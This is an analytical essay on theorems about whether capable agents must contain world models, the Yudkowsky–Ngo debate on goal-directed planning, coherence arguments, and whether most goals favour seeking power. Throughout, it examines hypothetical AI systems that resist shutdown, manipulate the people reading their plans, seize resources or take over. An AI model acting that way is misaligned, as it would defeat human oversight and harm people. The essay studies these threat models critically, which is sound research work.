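Richens and colleagues also proved a theorem about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limits on the individual transition probabilities. Suppose the robot can push or pull the door and wants it open at the next step. If it pushes, an observer can infer that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but the chances of success could be 90 and 10 percent or 2 and 1 percent. The need for a world model therefore comes from pursuing goals with several steps, not from competence alone.

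### The good regulator theorem

The claim that successful control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They thought the proof would give neuroscience a theoretical foundation, reasoning that the brain regulates its owner's survival and so must model its environment.

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. For a thermostat, the system could be the weather and the outcome the temperature of a room. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of how spread out the outcome's probabilities are. Suppose a thermostat chooses at random between high and low heat on cold days, and the two settings produce different room temperatures. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the setting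 whose temperature is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never chooses at random between responses that lead to different outcomes. It might still choose at random between settings that produce the same temperature, but Conant and Ashby considered this unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system, and they called it a model of the system.

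A constant response satisfies this definition. If a deep cellar stays at 12°C in any weather with the heater off, a controller that never turns the heater on is optimal and involves no randomness. It has a fixed response to each kind of weather, but that response is always the same, so nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) concludes that the result is a neat theorem about entropy but says little about models. The essay also repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as good because low entropy is the only test of success.

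The alignment researcher John Wentworth called the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he added conditions under which an optimal regulator does need a model. Suppose someone reads a barometer in the morning, writes a note, and later has to bet on rain using only the note. If all bets are at even odds, the note only has to record whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds could be anything, the note has to distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 90 percent chance, because they lead to different decisions on some bets. If the note also has to be as short as possible, it will record the chance of rain and nothing else about the barometer.

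Conant and Ashby's regulator faces only one task, whereas Wentworth's has to prepare for many without knowing which will come. Wentworth proved that under such conditions, what the regulator stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's states given its observations. Richens and colleagues' agent similarly has to do well at many different goals.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead kept the claim that every good regulator has a model but weakened what "model" means. They proved that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator's internal states as beliefs about which states of the environment are possible, with sensory input updating those beliefs consistently. The model may be trivial. For instance, the cellar controller needs only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging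 belief to it. This weaker definition covers simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model, but we learn very little about a new system by predicting that it will have a model in this sense.

### Selection theorems

Wentworth proposed a research programme around results of this kind in *Selection Theorems*, also from 2021. A *selection theorem* is a proof that any system performing well enough on some class of tasks must have a certain internal structure. If natural selection, training or competition between companies favours good performance on those tasks, it will also favour that structure. We need separate evidence that the process does favour good performance, just as we need separate evidence that a cash register follows the rules of fair payment.

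Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved another such theorem in 2024, about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. These agents need to know what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that this is more than an agent needs to reach new goals in an unchanged environment. If two things always change together, an agent can often plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it may need to know once somebody interferes with one of them.

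### Agents that act at random

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state of the environment. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If the robot sometimes chooses an arm at random, the observer can record which arm it is more likely to raise. This works only if δ is below 1/2, because a robot that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best achievable chance. Its choices would contain no information about the door. The guarantee is also weaker, since with 50 attempts, p = 0.5 and no regret, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

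Cifuentes also simplified the goals for agents that do not act at random. The goal of opening the door exactly three times in ten pushes combines 120 sequences of successes and failures. Each simpler goal includes only two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.3, three failures in a row have a 34 percent chance and four have a 24 percent chance. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one success but prefers one success to four failures. These two choices alone show that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

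### When the agent cannot see everything

Cifuentes' theorem still holds if the agent cannot see anything useful, for instance because every state looks the same. The agent only has to choose the likelier alternative with its first action. After that it can move at random, because it will eventually make the required attempts and there is no penalty for delay. It can even achieve the goal without knowing that it has done so.

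This is also the most serious criticism of the original proof, because the goals that reveal the world model do not require the agent to find its way around intelligently. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if goals had to be achieved quickly. The result does fail in some environments if goals are about what the agent observes instead of the true states. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can be perfect at goals about its observations without knowing any transition probabilities.

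In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) handled hidden states by asking what an agent has to remember, and required good performance only on average. The proofs use bets on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If an event has an 80 percent chance and the agent bets against it 10 percent of the time, it wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of its bets. The best possible rate is 80 percent, so its regret, the shortfall as a fraction of the best rate, is 0.06 / 0.8 = 0.075. Conversely, an agent whose regret on this bet is at most 0.075 must bet on the event at least 90 percent of the time.

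Suppose a lamp at the start of a corridor shows whether food is probably on the left or the right, and the junction at the far end always looks the same. The lamp is right 90 percent of the time, and both signals are equally common. An agent that does not remember the lamp is right half the time on average, which gives it a regret of 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. Any agent with a much lower regret must remember something about the signal, whether the memory is in neurons, in a chip or in a mark the agent carries.

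At even odds, a perfect agent bets the same way on a 60 percent chance and a 90 percent chance, so its bets do not reveal exact probabilities. Nayebi showed that one can recover the probabilities by letting the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. If the agent prefers the bet to a 65 percent lottery but not to a 75 percent one, it is acting as if the event's probability is between 65 and 75 percent.

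But even exact transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure some patients and prevent equally many others from recovering. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent can perform well on these goals without knowing whether a particular patient would have recovered untreated.

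### Agents with the same memory

Nayebi also proved that two agents' memory states correspond one-to-one if both agents have almost no regret on the same set of bets and neither agent's memory makes distinctions beyond those the bets require. In the corridor, for example, one agent might store "left" or "right" where the other stores 0 or 1.

The condition about extra distinctions is hard to meet. An agent that also remembers the colour of the walls can bet just as well as one that doesn't, but the colour can't be worked out from the other agent's memory. Large neural networks have room for many such extras, and researchers have measured only partial agreement between them. Nayebi suggests that shared demands could explain some of that agreement. The theorem supports this for the information the tasks require, but it does not show that two networks will arrange that information in the same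 way or use the same procedure.

Some of Nayebi's other results establish less than their names suggest. One, on "informational modularity", shows that an agent facing several separate groups of tasks must keep in memory the distinctions needed for each group, but a single undivided memory could keep them all. Another shows that memory must track hidden conditions that reverse the best bet. Nayebi compares this to emotion, but a plain record of the current condition would also meet the requirement.

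Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If the agent's goals never depend on the colour of the walls, good performance is no reason to expect that it has learned the colour. So to predict what a capable AI system must know about, one has to look at which tasks it does well, because general competence is too vague a description.

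### Encoding a model without planning with it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their environment of 20 states and 5 actions, for example, has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts, k can take 51 values, so the method needs about 102,000 choices. An agent could store the right first action for each choice in a table of about 13 kilobytes and then act at random, which Cifuentes showed is good enough for these goals. An observer could recover an accurate world model from the agent's choices, although the agent never predicts anything.

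Such a table could not cover every goal of that depth, because the number of possible goals grows far too fast. An agent that can handle goals it has not seen before therefore needs something more compact. A model combined with a planning procedure is an obvious candidate, though the theorem does not prove it is the only one.

The theorem implies that whoever fills in the table must either know the transition probabilities or find the right choices by trial and error, which amounts to learning the same thing. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. If no system can learn how some part of the world works, no agent can be reliably competent at long goals there.

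They also suggest extracting world models from capable agents to check whether the agents' plans are safe, especially in areas the agents understand better than people do. But an observer has to describe each goal in terms of particular states and actions, and so must already know which states matter. The method can then supply the probabilities the observer lacks, though it may still miss a rare accident.

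Contrary to Brooks, the theorem shows that a general agent must learn how its environment works. It does not show that the agent needs a separate internal map to consult before it acts, the part of the traditional picture Brooks most wanted to abandon.

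## Whether hard tasks require goal-directed planning

An agent's choices can encode an accurate model of its world even if the agent never uses a model to plan. According to one argument about AI risk, this lack of planning makes little difference to how dangerous the agent is. Anything that reliably achieves difficult outcomes has to steer towards them, so the danger comes from the task rather than the kind of machine that does it. Two AI safety researchers debated this argument online in September 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended it and Richard Ngo doubted it.

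### The work and the engine

Yudkowsky uses *consequentialism* to mean choosing actions because of their predicted results, not the moral theory of the same name. He has asked people to imagine a broken time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips, to show that the danger need not involve a mind. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a similar device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If someone sets the pump to "heads" and flips a coin, the coin lands heads.

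Suppose a weak football team has a 1 percent chance of winning its next match by playing well, and a 4 percent chance of winning because a road accident injures the other team's best players. If a fan sets the pump to produce a win, the team will win, but there is a four in five chance that an accident will be the reason. The pump only selects futures in which the team wins, without any aim of hurting anyone.

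Yudkowsky argued that any strong search for ways to reach a goal is dangerous for the same reason. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a good enough search for ways to make paperclips can find that fact. In a comment on the published conversation, he advised a reader to "understand the work before understanding the engines". The work is moving the world into a narrow set of outcomes, and the engine is whatever moves it, such as a brain, a neural network or a time machine.

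Yudkowsky did not put this in Marr's terms, but his claim can naturally be interpreted as one at the computational level, because it is about what any successful system has to do rather than how the system does it.

But there is more than one way to steer towards an outcome. The pump causes accidents because it picks winning futures in proportion to how likely they already were. A team that trains for a year and then wins has also steered towards a difficult outcome, without hurting anyone.

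*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by the forum writer Raemon, tries to explain why most successful plans for a hard task would be harmful. It retells a conversation with John Wentworth in partly fictional form. The fictional Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer. Most would fail. Most of those that would work involve gaining resources and power, usually in ways that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan can violate them in many ways. A system that only answers questions would have the same problem as one that acts, because the problem comes from "the actual raw difficulty of the search".

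The size of this problem depends heavily on how the search works. Suppose a plan to cure cancer has to get 20 yes-or-no details right to be acceptable to people. If the search ignores those details and each is right half the time, only about one working plan in a million is acceptable. If the system has learned enough about people to get each detail right 97 percent of the time, the share rises to 54 percent. That is still far too low if one bad plan could be deadly, but the task is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the system has learned and how it uses it.

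### Plans that somebody else carries out

Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. It would have to reason about consequences without trying to bring any about. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system might be somewhat safer, but replied that anyone could give it the real situation as its hypothetical one, and it would then produce dangerous plans without any change to its internals. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that it would still only describe its plans. Yudkowsky answered that someone could have the plans carried out by adding one more line of code.

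This is a good reason to expect that people will turn planning systems into agents, but a weaker reason to think that a planning system would do harm if nobody added the line that makes it an agent.

Yudkowsky also replied that a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" produces a high-level plan quite safely but has done none of the hard work. To find a plan people could not have found themselves, he argued, a system has to predict how complicated parts of the world will respond, including the people who read the plan. Ngo wondered whether training could produce a system that spends 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating its readers. Yudkowsky thought even 1 percent would be lethal if the system was designing microscopic machines and thinking about how to kill its operators.

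### Why training might find a general planner

Even if a hard task requires steering, a system might be able to steer only within that task. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars. The system may never drive a blue car, but it will have learned nearly everything it needs to drive one. Hard problems contain many smaller problems, and he expected training to produce one set of general methods for all of them before it produced a separate trick for each.

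He did not claim this was unavoidable. He said very little holds for every possible design, and repeatedly described the danger as what happens "by default". He even thought a system might prove a famous open conjecture in number theory by combining a huge memory of shallow proof patterns with a very deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

The claim that a difficult outcome requires steering is about the problem being solved. The argument also claims that training will find a general planner first, which is about inductive bias. A difference in mechanism between the systems being compared could undermine the second claim without affecting the first.

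Some systems get results without planning, and Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* calls them "pseudoconsequentialist". A program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may repeat whatever moves won before. Natural selection, a process that involves no prediction, produced spiders whose webs catch prey. The difference from planning becomes clear when the environment changes. After humans began using birth control, their genes went on producing bodies suited to a world without it.

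A task can be very hard without requiring planning, as long as the system has had enough practice and conditions stay the same. Planning becomes much more useful when a system meets obstacles that are new to both it and its ancestors. If someone reverses the controls in Pong, a player that relies on old habits will miss the ball until it has learned new ones, but a player that can predict the effect of the change can adjust at once. "Difficult" is therefore too vague a description of the tasks that should worry us, because their novelty also matters.

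### Money pumps

Yudkowsky also argued that systems come to resemble ideal planners as they get better at hard tasks, because their parts have to stop working against one another. Suppose a system trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple and gained nothing. Training that removes many such small losses would make the system more consistent overall, even if no part of it checked for consistency.

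*Coherence arguments* are an attempt to make this precise. Suppose an agent prefers a seaside holiday to one in the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the seaside. It has a ticket to the seaside and will pay 10 dollars to swap any ticket for one it prefers.

| Trade | Ticket held afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Seaside | 0 dollars |
| Seaside for city | City | 10 dollars |
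| City for mountains | Mountains | 20 dollars |
| Mountains for seaside | Seaside | 30 dollars |

The agent has paid 30 dollars to end up with the ticket it started with, and after ten rounds it will have paid 300. This is a *money pump*. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study, describes a version in which the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, so ignorance doesn't explain its losses.

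Such arguments often appear with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under this theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising *expected utility*, the expected value of the outcomes to the agent. One condition is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The holiday preferences break this condition. Another is completeness, which requires the agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. The other two conditions concern gambles. If capable agents avoid money pumps, and only agents that meet all four conditions can avoid them, then capable agents will act as expected-utility maximisers.

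In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the second premise and argues that the theorem contains no claim about exploitation. The claim that an agent must meet the theorem's conditions to avoid losses comes from money-pump arguments, which rely on further assumptions that may be false.

Thornley attacks the completeness condition most directly. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday and a violin, and adding 10 dollars to the holiday does not change that. The agent is not indifferent between the two, because then the extra 10 dollars would make it prefer the holiday. It might swap the holiday with the 10 dollars for the violin, then swap the violin for the holiday alone, and so lose 10 dollars. It can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the holiday with the money,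 it would refuse the holiday without it. Thornley points out that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences.

One critic replied that a money pump, combined with an established result about undominated decision rules, does give a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the pump rules out only cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, has no cycle for a trader to exploit. Its preferences are still not transitive, so the representation theorem does not apply. I find this convincing as a point about the theorem.

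An agent can also avoid exploitation while still having exploitable preferences. An AI with the holiday preferences might never meet anyone who offers all three trades, or it might notice the pattern after one round and stop. Yudkowsky's apples example shows that an agent can waste resources even when no trader exploits it, but training will remove only waste that lowers the agent's score. Other inconsistencies may remain, just as a cash register's error on huge totals can go uncorrected in a shop that never has them.

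Expected utility may still be a useful approximation. A weak chess player has hardly any better way to predict a strong opponent's next move than to assume it will be a good one, even though the opponent makes mistakes. We may be in a similar position when predicting a highly capable AI.

### Coherent about what?

We cannot infer what an agent values from its consistency alone, because consistent preferences can concern how it acts as well as the outcomes it reaches. For example, an AI that manages investments might value both profit and honesty, and refuse to lie to clients for any amount of money. It would earn less than an AI that valued only profit, but its refusal to lie would not make it vulnerable to a money pump.

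If preferences can cover every detail of an agent's behaviour, coherence rules out almost nothing. A robot that twitches at random could be maximising the value of exactly those twitches. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) avoids this by considering an agent that values only the final state, in a world where each action has one definite result. Suppose a robot can reach both the workshop and the garage from either the hall or the yard. It goes to the workshop from the hall, but to the garage from the yard. No strict ranking of the two destinations fits both choices.

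If a robot cares only about where it ends up, coherence has consequences that can be checked. But the robot would still be coherent if it also cared about its route, for example because it disliked walking through mud. Coherence arguments therefore support Yudkowsky's conclusion only if capable systems mainly value distant outcomes, and showing that they do requires a separate argument about what training produces.

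### Chess programs

Chess programs plan far ahead and beat every human, but people don't fear that one will take over the world. Arbital describes them as consequentialists in a narrow domain. They choose moves for their results, but the only results they consider are board positions. A person can plan across domains, for example by choosing a good move to win a chess tournament, then using the prize money to rent a car and fetch milk.

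An ordinary chess program is harmless because it considers only legal moves, not because its search is weak. A reader of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagined a system that looks for any plan likely to beat a grandmaster. It might advise its user to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that someone knew about his affair there and would lose on purpose. The ordinary program cannot find this plan, however long it runs.

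In chess, too, a program can be certain to win without its moves being fixed, because the goal of winning does not decide between several winning moves. Arbital suggests that, as a program moves far beyond human ability, observers can no longer describe its moves in any way that predicts better than "it makes the moves that will win". A reader there asked about two superhuman programs with different styles, one daring and one defensive. Both would beat any human, but an expert who could tell them apart would see them win in different ways.

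### Where danger begins

In a comment on Raemon's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks and asked where the argument starts to work. These included beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He accepted that the argument might work for taking over the galaxy. It clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. Since the argument has the same form in every case, we need something else to tell whether it works for curing cancer.

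One reader proposed that a task is safer if it is easy and isolated from the real world. By that standard, founding a company is dangerous because success depends on outwitting competitors. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level, and nobody in the exchange had a way to calculate where it should fall.

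Researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This gives some support to Ngo's guess, because it shows that an extremely hard, isolated problem can be solved without a takeover. It does not show that the solver had to be narrow or lacked general planning ability. Other readers had replied that a sufficiently powerful optimiser would be dangerous even when playing chess, since it might seize more computers to check its moves. Ngo agreed, but he was asking about the first system able to do a task, not the most powerful one imaginable.

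In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo hoped that the first systems able to do valuable research would be much better at research than at gaining power. He gave several reasons. Evolution shaped human brains for surviving and competing with other people, and hardly at all for science, so humans may be easier to beat at science than at politics. A system trained mainly to predict might understand the world far better than we do but lack the mechanisms for pursuing goals. Running a company requires motivation, long-term memory and consistency over long periods, which a question-answering system might never need.

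Yudkowsky accepted that a system with little agency might produce useful mathematics, but he doubted that it could do research on controlling AI, which requires hypotheses about the real world and often experiments. Choosing an experiment is already a kind of planning, since one has to find a set-up whose results would tell two hypotheses apart. He also thought people underestimate how much science and gaining power have in common because they do not know how either works. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make separate abilities look like one. Yudkowsky granted this, since someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any creature able to see could also hear.

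More generally, Ngo worried that Yudkowsky trusted a single abstract idea too much, as he had before. Yudkowsky had once emphasised rapid self-improvement by AI, but he acknowledged that systems had become far more capable without it. When they returned to this comparison later, Yudkowsky replied that consequentialism is a different and much simpler idea. The earlier surprise is a reason for caution about how and when a general planner will appear, but it is weaker evidence about whether difficult outcomes require steering.

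### Agents that keep going for days

In 2021, Ngo illustrated his view with an imaginary agent trained on experiments that last hours or days. It would reason well over those periods, but if someone ran it for a month, it would forget what it was doing because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky doubted the limit would hold. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens that could handle about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising, but said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little.

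By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This persistence has at least three possible sources, each with different implications for the argument.

A hard task may itself require goal-directed planning. Suppose a job has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If it never corrects a mistake, it completes the whole job only 8 percent of the time. If it notices each failure and tries once more, with the same chance of success, it completes the job 88 percent of the time. Any system that reliably finishes such jobs must either make very few mistakes or recover from them, whatever its architecture, and this is the part of Yudkowsky's argument that does not depend on mechanism.

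Goal-directed planning could also come from training for agency, since developers want agents that finish long jobs and reward systems for finishing them. Ngo's prediction was about systems without such training, so the success of systems with it does not refute him. But it makes his safer path less likely in practice, because the training he hoped developers could leave out is commercially valuable.

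Agents may also have learned persistence from people. Their training text contains many accounts of programmers who hit an error, tried something else and eventually fixed it. Arbital argues that an AI that imitates a person who plans must represent planning internally, so imitation would not remove the ability. But people also stop to ask permission, abandon projects and go home, and an imitator might copy those habits.

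The success of these agents is not enough to tell the three sources apart, because it is expected under all three. One could compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning, giving both the same tools and the same long jobs. Jobs that turn out to be impossible, or that the user cancels halfway, would be more informative. An agent that persists only because the task requires it should stop when persistence no longer helps. If it carries on, it has learned something that the task did not require.

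## Whether most goals favour seeking power

Suppose a capable AI system plans towards distant outcomes, and its goal is to play good chess. It cannot play once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even though its goal sounds harmless. A system with a quite different goal would have the same reason. If this reasoning holds for most goals, we can predict part of what a capable agent will do without knowing its goal.

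### One argument for every design

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems "of any design" would try to improve themselves, keep their goals from changing, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless somebody deliberately counteracted these tendencies. In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described a chess robot that stops people from unplugging it, breaks into other machines to copy itself and steals resources. Omohundro added that it made no difference whether engineers built the robot with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

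In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into two theses. Both use the distinction between a *final goal*, which an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal*, which it wants as a means to something else.

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant AI could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce.

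The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals. Bostrom lists five: surviving, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, improving one's technology and gaining resources. The sand-counter would want all five, since each would help it count more sand.

Bostrom attached conditions that later summaries often drop. The agent's final goal has to concern the future. An agent that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy. An agent may also change its own final goals, for instance so that others can trust its promises. Technology and resources are worth pursuing only if their benefits outweigh the effort, and an agent among equally powerful rivals may gain little by expanding. Bostrom expected the strongest effects in a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals and easy ways of gathering resources.

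Whether a goal favours seeking resources can depend on time as much as on rivals. Bostrom points out that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources forever to check that it had made 32. This requires that checking has no drawback. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk, so the agent has a reason not to.

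### What the argument needs from the machine

Omohundro and Bostrom derive an agent's behaviour from its goals, the results of its available actions, and the assumption that it chooses actions that serve its goals. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the agent runs on neurons or chips, so in Marr's terms it is at the computational level, like the calculation of how far to trust sight and touch.

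The argument that most goals favour seeking power does not assume a taste for status and dominance. A common objection is that people seek power because evolution gave them this taste, while no AI has such a history. That is a real difference in mechanism, but it leaves the argument intact. Bostrom observes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return. People file them because doing so prevents trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

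The assumption that the agent chooses actions that serve its goals is different, because it is about the system. A program that repeats whatever worked before may not act on an instrumental reason, however good. Coherence arguments do not establish which systems choose actions this way. Even for those that do, the claim that "most" goals favour survival or power requires a way of counting goals.

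### Three rooms and an off switch

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) argues that most goals tend to favour seeking power. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to a workshop, a library and a garden, pick one of them and stay there. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the four end states are given rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in random order. The highest reward falls on one of the three rooms in 18 of the 24 possible orders, so entering the corridor is the best plan in 75 percent of them. With 999 rooms, it would be the best plan in 99.9 percent.

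The theorem covers environments where the cases are harder to count. It compares the options that two actions leave open. One set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping some labels turns the second set into part of the first. Here, swapping "off" with "workshop" turns the single option, off, into one of the corridor's three options.

If an assignment of rewards makes being off the best outcome, swapping the rewards of "off" and "workshop" makes the workshop the best outcome, so the robot should enter the corridor. Each assignment that favours the off switch therefore has its own partner that favours the corridor. The assignments that make the library or the garden best also favour the corridor, and they are left over after this pairing. Among all the rearrangements of a set of rewards, more therefore favour the corridor than the off switch. The figure of 75 percent comes from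 counting the rearrangements in this particular case.

Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their formula, the power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The average runs over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 1/2, because the robot gets one random reward forever. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three random rewards.

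The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most ways of assigning rewards to these situations, although hardly any of those reward schemes resemble the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Their proof does not cover the conjecture that such agents also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

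The result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. A robot that values only the next step compares one state, being off, with one other, being in the corridor, and random rewards favour each equally often. Seeking power also isn't always the best way to achieve a goal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Power is measured as an average across goals, and a few goals that benefit enormously raise that average.

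### Taking resources from a place one doesn't care about

We learn little about resources by counting end states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's total score is the sum of its scores for each region. The agent can be indifferent to a region, meaning nothing that happens there changes its score, and still have reason to take the region's resources for use elsewhere.

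Suppose a robot cares only about what its workshop produces, not about the meadow next door. Covering the meadow with solar panels takes 10 units of energy and eventually yields 100. The robot should build the panels, because it can use the extra 90 units in the workshop and loses nothing it values. In the model, the meadow is safe only if the robot cares about its state or if using its resources would yield no more than it takes. The robot will also trade with others, but only while trade brings it more than taking what they have.

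This argument does not require a random goal, and it explains how indifference could lead to harm. But its conclusion follows almost directly from the set-up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this, saying the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro persuasive. A robot in a real meadow would also have to consider that the owner might call the police.

### When being off counts as nine states

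In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out that Turner and colleagues' result depends on treating shutdown as a single state. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, doing harmless things such as counting sheep. If the robot's off switch leads to nine such dreams instead of one blank state, there are twelve end states, and the best one for a randomly chosen goal is a dream 75 percent of the time. Most goals now favour shutdown, the reverse of the original example, although the robot is just as harmless in Dreamland as it was in the blank state.

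According to Thorstad, defenders of the theorem have two awkward replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much alike and value them about equally. The second reply is surely better, but defenders who give it concede that the number of states was never good evidence about what an agent would do.

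Whether several states count as one outcome or many depends on what the agent cares about. To a robot that wants a tidy garden, the nine dreams are a single outcome, because the garden goes untended in all of them. The workshop and the library may be the same outcome too. Counting states in a diagram is therefore a poor way to judge how much an agent could affect what it cares about by staying on. This objection is about how the problem is described, and it would apply to any agent, whatever its parts.

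### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tries to assume as little as possible about an agent's desires, and so assigns a random value to each complete way the world could turn out. The values are independent of one another, have the same average, and are as likely to be above it as below it. Each complete way the world could turn out includes the agent's own actions, so an agent might prefer to get what it wants without taking over anything.

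In a single choice between two actions, each is then equally likely to be the better one. Gallow found three biases in more complicated choices.

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose action A leads to one world for certain, while B and C are each a coin flip between two worlds. If the values follow a bell curve, A is the best choice 37 percent of the time and B and C are each best 32 percent of the time. An average of two random values is less likely to be extreme than a single value. The effect is limited, since A's share rises only to 48 percent if B and C each spread their chances evenly over a hundred worlds.
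- **Keeping one's desires.** An agent can keep its present desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two worlds, and changing them gives it a third. If the three values come from the same distribution, keeping is best two thirds of the time.
- **Keeping options open.** Somebody offers an agent a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it takes one. It should take the first prize only if that is the best of the five, so it waits 80 percent of the time.

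The last of these matches the example of the robot's corridor, so Gallow and Turner's group agree that random goals favour keeping options open. They disagree about what follows for survival and power. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices. Under Gallow's assumptions, an agent that picks a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option at once, even though each round has a one in six chance of killing it.

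Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, an agent with random desires might be somewhat more likely to attack humanity than to pursue a career in gardening, but unlikely to do either. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

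Whether most goals favour seeking power depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different worlds are unrelated. Suppose a robot has ten days to adjust a dial that starts at zero. Each day it can turn the dial one step up or down, or leave it. On the first day only, it can instead fit a lever that makes every later turn ten steps. If each complete history has its own unrelated value, the robot fits the lever 25 percent of the time, because each of the four possible first moves leads to the same number of histories.

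Now suppose the robot wants the dial as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −90 to 90. The lever gets it closer for 150 of the 181 targets, or 83 percent, and leaves it further away for only 18. After the first day the robot has three choices a day whether or not it has the lever. The lever helps because it gives each choice a larger effect. That is much closer to what people usually mean by power than having more choices is.

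Gallow chose unrelated values in order to be neutral, but this is a strong assumption. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips probably also likes one with a million and one. Most goals that anyone would give an AI are like the dial in this way, so Gallow's model probably understates how often tools and resources are useful. That doesn't make 83 percent the right figure outside the example.

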